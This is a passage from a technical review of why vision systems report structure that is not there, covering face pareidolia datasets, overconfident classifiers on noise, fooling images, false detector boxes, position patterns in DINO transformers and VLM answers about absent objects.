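They found the images by searching the web for "looks like a face", which returns pictures in which somebody has already noticed one, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often ordinary objects resemble faces. The annotator also judged that 53% of the faces were deliberate, as on a toy or a decorated mug. A detector that reports one of these has not clearly made a mistake, because it has found a picture of a face. The dataset is therefore better suited to comparing detectors with each other, or with people, than to measuring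 false alarms. Chen and colleagues used 4,536 of its images to test VLMs.

### Training detectors on animal faces

RetinaFace was originally trained to detect human faces on WIDER FACE, a standard collection of nearly 400,000 faces. Hamilton and colleagues trained copies of it further on different kinds of images, then tested each copy on held-out pictures from Faces in Things. In this second round of training, 90% of the images came from the new source and the rest from WIDER FACE, so that each copy could still detect human faces. They ran the experiment on two versions of RetinaFace, one built on the network MobileNet and the other on ResNet50.

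The score is average precision, which combines the share of marked faces a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, across all confidence cut-offs. A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Further training | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

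More training on human faces made little difference to the score, but training on animal faces raised it substantially. The animal pictures covered 334 species and varied far more in shape and colouring than human faces do. Distorting the human training images had much less effect. Fog, motion blur and random noise helped slightly, and most other distortions didn't help at all.

Hamilton and colleagues write that training on animal faces closes around half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. This is true for ResNet50, which gained 11.8 of a possible 23.5 points, but not for MobileNet, which gained 6.9 of 24.1 points, or 29%.

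Training on illusory faces also improved the detection of animal faces, so the two kinds of image seem to share useful features. Hamilton and colleagues also found that, inside the detector, features from animal and illusory faces formed a cluster separate from human faces. This is weaker evidence, because they had trained that detector on both animal and illusory faces, and the training itself could have brought the two together. Some of the benefit of training on animal faces may also come from the fifth of the dataset that looks like animals.

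### Did evolution make people see faces in things?

Hamilton suggested to MIT CSAIL that pareidolia may come from something older than human social life, "like quickly spotting a lurking tiger" or seeing which way a deer is looking. Missing a predator is far more dangerous than mistaking a bush for one, so natural selection could have favoured a face detector that sometimes finds faces where there are none. This explanation fits the fast brain response to illusory faces that Wardle and colleagues measured. It also fits the finding, cited by Hamilton and colleagues, that rhesus monkeys look longer at objects with illusory faces than at other objects.

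The detector experiment can't show that evolution was responsible, because RetinaFace did not evolve. It learned from labelled pictures, which is closer to how people learn during their lifetimes. Children see pets, picture books, cartoons and toys with faces, and this experience could broaden their idea of a face without any inherited tendency. The experiment shows that training on a wider range of faces can produce more pareidolia in a machine. Göbel and colleagues also suggest that evolution may explain why nearly 40% of the things people drew were animals, but their result can't show that evolution was responsible either.

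The evidence from monkeys is ambiguous too. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* compared how face-responsive cells in monkeys reacted to ten pictures with illusory faces and ten ordinary objects that people had rated as equally face-like. The cells still responded more to the pictures with illusory faces. How face-like an object looks to people therefore does not fully explain the cells' responses, so a monkey's reaction to such a picture does not establish that the monkey sees a face.

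Animal faces may not be essential. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained five networks of the same design on different combinations of tasks. They showed each network the pictures from the study by Wardle and colleagues and examined whether its internal responses to illusory faces resembled its responses to real faces. The resemblance was clear in a network trained only to sort objects into 423 categories (a peak correlation of 0.31) and weak in one trained only to tell people's faces apart (0.12). Learning to categorize objects was therefore enough to produce the resemblance, although many of the object photographs happened to contain faces.

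Gupta and Dobs covered parts of each picture and recorded how the networks' classifications changed. Only the network trained on both tasks relied on an object's "eyes" when classifying it as a face, as people do. None of the networks could feed expectations back to earlier stages of processing, so expectation may not be necessary for seeing faces in objects, though it may matter more for seeing them in noise.

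Both sets of experiments suggest that a detector needs broad visual experience to respond to illusory faces, but their results differ on what that experience has to include. Even after training on animal faces, both versions of RetinaFace still performed far worse than the versions trained on illusory faces. The vision researcher Pietro Perona, who was not involved in the work, told MIT CSAIL that learning from examples, including animal faces, "goes only half-way to explaining the phenomenon".

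### Animals in clouds

Standard recognition systems do no better at finding animals in clouds. In *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) tested CLIP and OneFormer, a system that labels and outlines objects, on 250 cloud shapes from 50 photographs of the sky, and neither system found any animals.

Horovicz and colleagues then tried to predict what people would see by using an image generator to turn each cloud into each of nine animals. They predicted that people would see an animal in the original cloud if OneFormer could recognise that animal after only a small change to the cloud. Participants reported a predicted animal 11% of the time and any other animal on the list 6% of the time. The method therefore partly predicted what people saw, but it missed 72% of the animals they reported.

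Participants watched a short video in which the cloud changed into the predicted animal and back. When they looked at the original cloud again, they reported the predicted animal 30% of the time. The video had just shown them what to look for, so this increase does not show that the predictions were better than they had first appeared.

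## Why classifiers and object detectors answer confidently when the input means nothing

Someone looking at television static can say there is nothing in it, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels usually can't, because its last step turns its scores into probabilities that always add up to 100%. That step forces the classifier to pick a label but not to be confident, so the high confidence needs a separate explanation.

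### How a classifier turns scores into probabilities

The last step is the softmax function. If a network has K labels and gives label k the score f_k, the probability of that label is

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three labels become 67%, 24% and 9%. Engineers usually call the highest of these the network's confidence.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and scores of −98, −99 and −100 give the same probabilities. You therefore couldn't tell from the probabilities if a network had given every label a very low score. Wider gaps between the scores raise the top label's probability. Multiplying 2, 1 and 0 by five gives 10, 5 and 0, which raises that probability to 99.3% without changing the order of the labels.

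A network could respond sensibly to static by giving all its labels the same score. With ten labels, each would get 10%, the lowest confidence possible. But the scores for meaningless inputs are often far apart, and this needs explaining.

### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the gaps between many networks' scores grow as the input moves away from the training data. Their theorem covers networks that combine weighted sums with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score changes linearly with the input.

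Take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. Because there are only finitely many regions and each has flat sides, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the score for label k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. As α increases, the top score pulls away from all the others, much as it does when 2, 1 and 0 are multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The confidence therefore approaches 100%. This happens for almost any starting image, unless two labels have exactly the same v_k, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network.

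Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't solve this problem because a larger α cancels out the division. Some other classifiers don't have the problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples, gives all labels nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from every example.

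The theorem doesn't cover vision transformers, whose attention layers do not follow straight-line formulas. It also doesn't directly apply to real images, because pixel values can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore tested what happens within the normal range of pixel values. They multiplied random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 8.1. When they clipped the pixel values back to the normal range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

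They also measured confidence on noise that was blurred but not multiplied. The last column below shows results for networks trained to give every label the same probability on similar noise.

| Training images | Average confidence on test images | On noise | On noise, after training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 10.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 10.0% |
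| Objects in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Objects in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 1.0% |

Training with noise brought confidence on noise down to the minimum and barely affected accuracy on real images. But small changes to the noise, chosen to raise confidence, brought the CIFAR-10 network's confidence back up to 98.5%. Training networks on the worst changes the researchers could find reduced this figure to 11.2%.

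Neither kind of training reliably helped with photographs of unfamiliar things. After training with noise, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 33%, but its confidence on the objects in CIFAR-100 stayed at 76%. A network can learn to have low confidence on noise and still be confident about an animal it has never seen.

### Images evolved to fool a network

A few years earlier, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) described images evolved so that a network would recognise them. The resulting patterns meant nothing to people, but networks labelled them as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. The researchers had expected the images to look like recognisable objects.

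The algorithm kept the image with the highest confidence so far for each label. It repeatedly picked one of these images, changed it at random and ran the network on the result. If the new image scored higher for any label than the image kept for that label, it replaced that image. Some runs changed individual pixels, which produced static. Others changed a small program that calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns such as stripes and grids.

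On handwritten digits, both methods quickly reached 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence was only about 22%, though 45 categories had an image with at least 99%. Regular patterns fooled it more easily, with a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 rounds.

Many of these patterns contained a distinctive part of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Removing some copies of a repeated part usually lowered the network's confidence a little, which suggests that it was adding up local details regardless of whether they formed a whole object. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the way a classifier learns boundaries between labels. The area on one side of a boundary can be far larger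 than the part that contains real examples, so an image can lie deep inside the "baseball" area but far from any photograph of a baseball.

The patterns partly transferred between networks. A second network with the same design and different random starting weights gave the same top label to 64% of the ImageNet patterns, but both networks were at least 99% confident on only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave matching labels to about a fifth of the patterns. With 1,000 categories, labels would match by chance only 0.1% of the time, so the networks had learned some of the same cues.

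Retraining had mixed results. The researchers added a "fooling images" category, trained a new network and evolved new images against it. This didn't help with digits, even after 15 rounds. With ImageNet, median confidence in the new images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures in the new category. People had made those pictures with the same kind of program, so the network had learned the program's style more than the difference between meaningful and meaningless images.

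The evolutionary algorithm searched through a huge number of images and kept the ones that the network classified with the highest confidence. The experiment therefore shows that such images exist, but not how often a network will encounter one by chance. The average confidence on random noise is better evidence for that.

### What DeepDream amplifies

A search can also begin with a photograph and strengthen whatever the network already responds to. Google published this technique, later known as DeepDream, in *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). The user picks a layer of the network, and a program repeatedly adjusts the image to strengthen that layer's existing response. If part of a cloud slightly activates features for birds, the first adjustment makes it look a little more like a bird, the features respond more strongly, and after many repetitions a detailed bird appears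 in the sky.

What appears depends on the layer chosen and on the training images. Early layers respond to edges, so they produce strokes and simple ornaments, while later layers produce whole objects. A network trained mostly on animals filled clouds with animals, and one trained on pictures of places produced scenery even from pure noise. Mordvintsev told Artnome (2018) that the work grew out of an attempt to sharpen images, in which the network "added some details, but not the ones I expected".

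Images generated from a network are useful for finding mistakes in what it has learned. When Mordvintsev and colleagues used a network to generate images of dumbbells, the images also showed muscular arms attached to them. The network had probably seen few dumbbells without someone lifting them, so its template for a dumbbell included part of a person.

DeepDream is weaker evidence about what a network would report in the original photograph, because it keeps changing the image until it contains a picture of a bird. A faint response to a cloud in a middle layer may never affect the final label, and the recognition systems that Horovicz and colleagues tested on unaltered clouds found no animals.

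### What networks report in white noise

Reverse correlation, the method that recovered an S from people's answers to random dots, also works on networks and doesn't alter the images. Researchers can run far more trials on a network than on a person because a network doesn't get tired. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) gave a million white-noise images to a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, then averaged the images that received each label. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits.

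The network labeled most of the noise "8", perhaps because an 8 shares much of its shape with other digits. Under Bayes' rule, an observer shown an uninformative image would fall back on the prior and give each digit a probability of about 10%, since the ten digits are about equally common in the training data. The network's preference for 8 comes instead from how it divides up inputs it never saw in training.

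A classification image that people can recognise does not necessarily describe the classifier better. Borji and Lin repeated the experiment with logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, and got averages that did not look like digits. They then used both sets of averages as templates to classify real digits. The unrecognisable averages were right 47.6% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the recognisable ones. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the averages did not resemble the objects but still classified 23.7% of test images correctly, against 10% by chance.

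When Borji and Lin showed networks trained on ImageNet a million images made from random wave patterns, the networks concentrated their answers on a few labels. ResNet152 never used 564 of its 1,000 labels, and GoogLeNet gave every image the same label. The images were much smaller than those the networks were trained on, which may have increased this concentration.

In *Superstitious Perception*, Laflamme and Enns (2019) compared a network with people directly. They asked volunteers to find a target in white noise, some by searching actively and others by letting the target come to them. The passive group's false alarms were related to how much the noise resembled the target, but the active group's were not. When Laflamme and Enns adjusted the network's criterion to match each group's false-alarm rate, its answers resembled the passive group's more closely.

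This difference makes sense because the network's answers depended only on the image. A person can also answer from memory or from a wish to please the experimenter, as two of Zimmermann and colleagues' participants said they had. White noise therefore reveals a template in both people and networks, but may reveal less about a person who is trying hard to find something.

### How an object detector produces a false box

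An object detector can return an empty list, which should give it an advantage over a classifier, but whether it does depends on how it rejects background. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors usually produce around 1,000 candidate boxes per image and discard those below a confidence threshold. Many then remove boxes that overlap a better one.

With so many candidates, even a small error rate per candidate can produce false boxes in many empty scenes. If each of 1,000 candidates in an empty scene had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the threshold, and the chances were independent, 63% of empty scenes would get at least one false box. Real candidates overlap and are not independent, but the detector still has to reject all of them to return an empty list.

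Objectness is a score for how likely a region is to contain an object of any kind. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. The first stage ranks regions by objectness and passes on the highest-ranked ones, however low their scores, so even a blank wall produces candidates. The second stage gives each candidate a probability for every category and for background. Standard software then discards the background probability and takes the most probable category. A region scored as 60% background and 30% "pedestrian" can therefore be labelled a pedestrian if the threshold is 25%.

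Wu and colleagues discarded every candidate box whose most probable class was background. On driving scenes, this raised the share of correct boxes from 61% to 76% but, as stricter criteria usually do, lowered the share of real objects found, from 72% to 64%.

SAM 3 is a model from Meta that finds whatever a short phrase describes. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, gave it a separate "presence score" for whether the thing is anywhere in the image, and they multiply each candidate's score by it. A candidate with a score of 90% drops to 9% if the presence score is 10%. They also trained the model on phrases for things that were absent but easy to confuse with something in the picture. However, *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that the presence score can also block correct detections, including those of camouflaged objects, even when part of the model finds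 the right place.

A detector may draw a false box because an object resembles a known category or because the background often accompanies one. Wu and colleagues found that a detector trained on driving scenes often reported horses as pedestrians. Another detector falsely reported birds in leafy scenes. Maps of the image regions that most influenced its answer highlighted the vegetation, which suggests that it had learned to associate leaves with birds. Such maps are indirect evidence, but the same explanation fits the dumbbells with arms.

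### How often detectors report absent objects

To count false boxes, Wu and colleagues collected 1,000 photographs of things that resemble the training categories and 1,000 of unrelated objects or plain backgrounds. They used software to exclude photographs that contained any of the training categories, so nearly every box a detector drew should be an error. They tested three detectors trained on BDD-100K, a collection of driving scenes, before and after extra training on such lookalikes.

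| Detector | False boxes on look-alikes, before | After | False boxes on unrelated images, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 701 | 133 | 666 | 85 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2,576 | 394 | 1,634 | 242 |
| RT-DETR | 3,145 | 967 | 1,220 | 426 |

These are counts of boxes, and one photograph can produce several, so RT-DETR's 3,145 does not mean that it made an error on every photograph. Not all the errors had high confidence scores. YOLOv10's boxes on the look-alikes had an average confidence of about 46%, well above the 25% threshold but far below the near-certain scores for the evolved images.

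Montoya and colleagues instead counted the images in which a detector reported at least one object. They used an older set of photographs that was supposed to contain none of the training categories. A Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes reported objects in 41% of the images in one part of the set and 55% in the other. For the same detector trained on 20 everyday categories, the figures were 73% and 64%. These rates somewhat overstate false structure, because some of the photographs did contain people or other objects from the training categories. Wu and colleagues estimate that about 13% of the objects detected in one part of the set really belonged to those categories.

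After Montoya and colleagues cleaned up the photographs, detectors confused unfamiliar objects with known ones most often when the two were similar, and mostly ignored very different objects. This supports the idea that false boxes usually depend on a partial match, though YOLOv10 made almost as many errors on unrelated images as on look-alikes.

Newer detectors that accept a written phrase have no fixed list of categories, which makes their errors harder to define. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on 179 street photographs, each with one labelled obstacle. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO found 154 of the obstacles but also produced 1,888 other boxes, while YOLO-World found only 22 and produced no other boxes. With the prompt "object on the street", YOLO-World found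 133 and produced 197 other boxes.

The study counts every extra box as a false positive, but the labels covered only the obstacles, so many of the extra boxes may have correctly marked other objects, such as parked cars. The threshold was also only 10%. The more useful result is that, after a small change of wording, YOLO-World found most of the obstacles it had previously been missing, but also produced many more extra boxes.

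### What training on near misses changes

For the extra training, Wu and colleagues used about 2,000 photographs of things that resemble the detector's categories but don't belong to them, and taught the detector to treat these things as background. YOLOv10's false boxes fell by 81% on look-alikes and 87% on unrelated images, while its average precision on its normal task fell by about one percentage point. For RT-DETR trained on everyday objects, false boxes on unrelated images fell by only 39%.

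In a separate comparison, training on the most similar categories reduced false boxes on look-alikes from 770 to 143, while training on the least similar ones reduced them only to 226. But training on the most similar categories lowered accuracy slightly more. Training on noise, by contrast, had not made Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network less confident about the objects in CIFAR-100.

A few training examples are enough to reduce a known problem. Training a detector on 100 photographs of horses reduced its false pedestrian detections on other horse photographs from over 1,000 to about 300. But someone first has to notice that horses cause the false detections.

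Removing a false box also doesn't always make a detector safer. A car might brake for a horse that its detector mislabels as a pedestrian, but a detector that has learned to treat horses as background won't report the horse at all. A count of false boxes doesn't include such misses. Montoya and colleagues point out that overlooking an unknown object can be as dangerous as mislabelling it, and even the special methods they tested correctly flagged only about 14% of unfamiliar objects that resembled known ones.

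### Do such inputs occur in practice?

Working cameras don't produce evolved patterns and seldom produce pure static. If only these inputs caused confident errors, the errors would matter mostly in deliberate attacks. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, imagined someone using a noise-like pattern to get past a face-recognition camera without bystanders noticing.

Unfamiliar objects are the best reply to this objection. Wu and colleagues used ordinary photographs of animals, objects and scenery that nobody had altered to fool a detector. Horses do appear on roads, and no training set contains everything that might appear there.

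Noise from instruments also causes errors. *Deuterium-deuterium fusion charged particle detection using CR-39 and Deep Learning Model* (2025) describes a network that looks for the marks particles leave in a type of plastic. The paper reports that the network found particles in 7 of 20 images of blank plastic. In *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026), a network that searches radio-telescope data for signs of alien technology flagged one kind of interference about as readily as real signals. It received only recordings made while the telescope pointed at the target, so it couldn't check whether the same signal appeared when the telescope pointed elsewhere. A filter that made this comparison removed the false alarms, but also the real detections.

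Fog and glare also make images unlike most training data, but none of these experiments measured their effect. Both hide detail, so they could cause a detector to miss objects as easily as to report ones that aren't there.

A system that runs all day can receive many inputs of a kind that is rare. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if one frame in 10,000 were unlike the training data, the system would receive about 11 such frames every hour. They would probably arrive in bursts, because an unfamiliar object stays in view for many frames.

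## Patterns that vision transformers impose on white noise

False structure in a vision transformer's features is harder to notice than a classifier's mistake of labelling white noise "baseball", because the features are only numbers until another component turns them into an answer. Lin and colleagues looked for it by feeding white noise to several transformers and checking whether neighbouring patches had more similar features than expected by chance.

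### Learning from images without labels

Most of their tests used DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, three generations of a model developed at Meta. All three are self-supervised, which means they learn from unlabelled images. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. A program cuts several crops from each photograph, and the student learns to match the teacher's outputs. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

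Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. DINO uses an image-level loss, which compares one summary of each crop and sets no targets for individual patches. For example, the student's summary of a crop showing a dog's head should match the teacher's summary of a crop showing the whole dog.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a patch-level loss, which comes from an earlier model called iBOT. The program hides some of the student's patches behind a placeholder, while the teacher sees the whole crop. For each hidden patch, the teacher outputs a set of probabilities q over categories that the network has invented for itself, and the student has to predict them with its own probabilities p:

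loss = −Σ q_k log p_k

The loss is lowest when p equals q. The student isn't given the hidden patch, so it has to predict the patch's likely content from the surrounding patches.

### Testing the features with noise

Lin and colleagues gave each model an image of white noise without training it further. From the last layer, they collected the "keys", the features the transformer uses to calculate how much each patch influences the others. In the medium-sized "Base" models, each key contains 768 numbers.

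They then found the main directions in these keys, each a weighted combination of the 768 numbers. The patches differ most along the first direction, and each later direction captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Each patch has one value along each direction, so the values for any one direction form a map of the image.

The pixels are independent, so neighbouring patches should have unrelated values. Moran's I measures whether they do:

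I = (N / W) × Σ w_ab c_a c_b / Σ c_a²

Here c_a is the value of patch a minus the average, and N is the number of patches. The weight w_ab is 1 if patches a and b share an edge and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. I is the average product of neighbouring values of c divided by the average squared value of c. It is close to 1 for a smooth map and close to 0 for a random one.

The researchers counted a direction as coherent if

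(I + 1/(N − 1)) × √N ≥ 3

On a grid of 28 by 28 patches, this requires an I of about 0.11. The researchers kept the leading directions up to the first one that failed, and called the space these directions span the pareidolic subspace. DINOv2's Base model had 62 such directions and DINOv3's had 13. The leading maps from DINOv3 were smooth waves, with an I between 0.96 and 1.00.

A high Moran's I doesn't show that the model produces the same pattern every time. A model that simply blurred the noise across neighbouring patches would also produce smooth maps, but they would change with the noise. To measure what stays the same, Lin and colleagues used eight noise images. They subtracted the average patch from each response R, averaged the first four responses to get A, and averaged the other four to get B. The pareidolia index is

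κ = (A · B) / average of (R · R)

As in reverse correlation, the dot in A · B means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. Suppose each response is a fixed pattern plus a random part. The random parts of A and B come from different images, so they contribute nothing to A · B on average. If the fixed pattern has three times the energy of the random part, κ is 0.75.

Among the Base models, DINO scored 0.20, DINOv2 scored 0.75 and DINOv3 scored 0.96. Nearly all of DINOv3's response was therefore the same for every noise image.

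The pattern also affects the models' features for ordinary photographs. In DINOv2's Base model, the coherent directions make up 8% of all directions but account for 53% of the variance. In DINOv3's Base model, they make up 2% of directions and account for 65% of the variance.

### Why the pattern hides objects

DINO became known for features that can be used to find objects without labels. One method, TokenCut, links patches with similar keys and divides the patches into two groups, ideally an object and its background. TokenCut gives every direction equal weight, but in DINOv3's Base model the coherent directions account for 65% of the squared distances between patches, so the split often follows the pattern instead of the object.

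The typical error is a box that runs along two edges of the image, covers at least 40% of it and misses the object. This error occurred in 34% to 58% of the photographs in a standard test set, depending on which DINOv2 or DINOv3 model supplied the features.

TokenCut always divides the image, so it returns a box even for noise. Across 50 noise images, the boxes varied with DINO's features, but 46 were the same with DINOv2's and all 50 were the same with DINOv3's.

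Lin and colleagues also added DINOv3's pattern to DINO's features. When the pattern accounted for about as much of the variance as it does in DINOv3, DINO's object discovery fell to DINOv3's level. The pattern was just as damaging when its values were shuffled across the patches. The harm therefore comes from how much irrelevant variation the pattern adds, and its smooth waves mainly help researchers find it.

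### Scaling the pattern down

The correction, called Pareidolic Subspace Calibration, shrinks the coherent directions until each varies about as much as a typical other direction does on noise. It multiplies the value along direction j by

α_j = √(median variance of the other directions / variance of direction j)

A direction with 100 times the median variance is multiplied by 0.1. One noise image is enough to calculate these factors for a model, and the same factors apply to every photograph.

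The table shows results for the Base models. For photographs, the score is the share in which the box overlaps a real object by at least half. For videos, it is the average overlap between the selected area and the object.

| Model | VOC07 photographs | COCO20K photographs | DAVIS-2016 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 68.7% | 59.0% | 77.6% |
| DINOv2 | 47.7% | 40.4% | 43.7% |
| DINOv2, corrected | 65.4% | 55.6% | 71.1% |
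| DINOv3 | 42.5% | 27.0% | 22.9% |
| DINOv3, corrected | 68.1% | 58.7% | 77.0% |

The correction adds no information about objects, so the features must already have contained that information. Shrinking 13 random directions in DINOv3 left its VOC07 score at 42.6%, which shows that the choice of directions matters. Shrinking the strongest directions found in photographs raised DINOv3's score to 59.1% but lowered DINOv2's to 30.1%, probably because some of those directions carry information about objects.

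How much the correction helps depends on which features TokenCut uses. It raised DINOv3's VOC07 score by 25.6 points with the transformer's keys and by 10.3 points with its final outputs.

### Tracing the pattern to the patch-level loss

A transformer processes an image in a series of blocks. Lin and colleagues calculated the pareidolia index at every block of 24 self-supervised models. A third of the way through, the index averaged about 0.72 both in models with a patch-level loss and in those with only an image-level loss. By the last block, it had fallen to 0.18 in the image-level models (range 0.08 to 0.24) but stayed high in those with a patch-level loss (0.48 to 0.96).

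Only four of the 24 models were trained with an image-level loss alone, and the models also differed in size and training data. So the researchers trained two small transformers on the same images in the same order, one with DINO's image-level loss and the other with the patch-level loss added. Within 10 passes through the data, the model with both losses had a much higher index in its last block. After training, it scored 5.6 points lower than the other model on object discovery but classified images better (69.7% against 66.3%).

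They also continued training a released iBOT model with and without its patch-level loss. Removing the loss lowered the index, and the model trained without it scored 8.4 points higher on object discovery than the model that kept it.

This is good evidence that patch-level training keeps the pattern strong, though each experiment compared only one pair of small models. Patch-level training also involves hiding patches, which could itself affect the pattern. But MSN, a model that hides patches and has only an image-level loss, scored 0.20, so hiding patches is probably not enough to keep the pattern strong.

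Developers have good reasons to keep the patch-level loss. Weng and colleagues trained matched models of four sizes and found that the loss improved classification, object detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel) at every size. It made tracking objects through video harder for the two smaller models but slightly easier for the two larger ones.

### Position signals and high-norm patches

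Every patch of white noise is statistically the same, so a response that recurs at one place in every noise image can depend only on the patch's position. Transformers need position information because attention alone doesn't account for the order of the patches. DINO and DINOv2 add a learned signal for each position before the first layer, while DINOv3 encodes position at every layer.

Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, tested how well a linear formula could predict a patch's position from its features on white noise. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, DINO scored 0.52, DINOv2 0.89 and DINOv3 0.98, the same order as for the pareidolia index. CLIP and an ordinary image classifier scored about zero even though they also encode position, so encoding position doesn't guarantee that the signal reaches the last layer. Training with a patch-level loss favours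 keeping the signal, because position helps to predict what a hidden patch contains.

An earlier paper, *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026), also used noise to find this signal. It reported that DINOv3 matched patches on the left of one photograph with patches on the left of another, regardless of what the patches showed. Removing the main directions of DINOv3's response to one noise image improved matching between photographs by up to 6.6 percentage points. The gain for DINOv2 was only 0.3 points. Cuttano and colleagues suspect that the cause is Gram anchoring, a step in DINOv3's training that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. This step can't fully explain the pattern that Lin and colleagues found, because the pattern is also strong in DINOv2, which doesn't use Gram anchoring.

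Cuttano and colleagues kept the original features for grouping patches within a photograph, where they consider position useful. Lin and colleagues found that position information makes this grouping worse. The difference may come from the methods, since Cuttano and colleagues build up many small regions, while TokenCut divides the whole image in two.

The pattern also differs from an artefact that *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports in about 2% of DINOv2's patches. The features of these patches had a norm, or overall size, roughly ten times larger than usual. The patches appeared mostly in plain background areas, where the model seemed to be storing information about the whole image. The artefacts disappeared when Darcet and colleagues added "registers", extra slots that belong to no patch.

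They had found these artefacts only in the Large and bigger versions of DINOv2. This fits the results of Lin and colleagues, in which registers raised the Large model's VOC07 score from 46.4% to 58.9% but the Base model's only from 47.7% to 49.0%. DINOv3 has built-in registers and still has the strongest pattern, so high-norm patches can't be the main cause.

### How far the comparison with people goes

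Lin and colleagues compare the pattern to human pareidolia because both may come from expectations that outweigh weak evidence. A model that has learned to predict hidden patches might also fill in patches of noise. This is plausible, but the experiments don't show that the waves represent anything the model expects to see, and they could just record position.

When people search for an S in noise, researchers can recover their template of the letter because their answers change with the noise. The pareidolia index instead measures the part of a response that doesn't change with the noise. A model that draws identical boxes on 50 noise images is therefore more like Qwen2-VL, which answered "Human" to every patch of flat colour, than like a person who finds an S in particular images.

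### Do trained systems make errors because of it?

TokenCut has no trained parts that could learn to ignore the pattern, but most practical systems add a trained output layer. Lin and colleagues trained simple output layers on DINOv3's features with and without the correction. Both versions scored 51.7% for segmentation and 77.2% for classification. A trained layer can learn its own weight for each direction, so it can compensate for a pattern that is too strong.

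These are overall scores on standard photographs, so they could hide errors on unusual inputs. Lin and colleagues did not test whether the pattern makes a trained detector report objects in noise, fog or empty scenes. Researchers could test this by training a detector on DINOv3's features and counting its false detections on such images with and without the correction.

Other work suggests that related artefacts have a small effect on trained systems. In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained an extra transformer block to remove position-related artefacts from DINOv2's features. Segmentation scores rose from 83.6% to 84.8% on one set of photographs, and object detection scores from 81.4% to 81.9%.

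The effect can be larger when a program has few labels to learn from. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a program to label every pixel in microscope images of battery materials, using only a few hand-drawn labels. With DINOv2's features, it failed to recognise some materials in the centre or at the bottom of the image, apparently because it had learned where the labels were as well as what the materials looked like. A version of DINOv2 retrained to carry less information about position gave more even results. The labels were unusually sparse and spread out, and Pawlowsky and colleagues note that adding more, closer together, can also improve the results.

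## How vision-language models describe what is not in the image

In a VLM that answers in text, a language model turns the image features into words. It has usually been trained on a huge amount of text before it processes any images, and that text affects what it predicts a picture will contain. It can therefore report false structure even when the image features are accurate.

### How image and text tokens produce an answer

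A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers. In the open models tested in *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a vision encoder converts the image into features, and a small connecting network converts these into image tokens in the same format as the text tokens. The language model receives both kinds in one sequence and mixes information between them. It then gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the first token of the answer.

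For a yes/no question, the balance between the two answers is

margin = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Suppose a model is asked, "Is there a fork next to the plate?" The wording favours "yes" by 3 on this scale, and the image favours "no" by 2. If the two were simply added, "yes" would lead by 1 and the model would give that answer with a probability of about 73%. Real networks don't combine them this simply, but a strong expectation can outweigh weak visual evidence in a similar way.

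*Seeing without Looking* reports this margin for photographs that contained the object named in the question. The researchers then removed the object in several ways.

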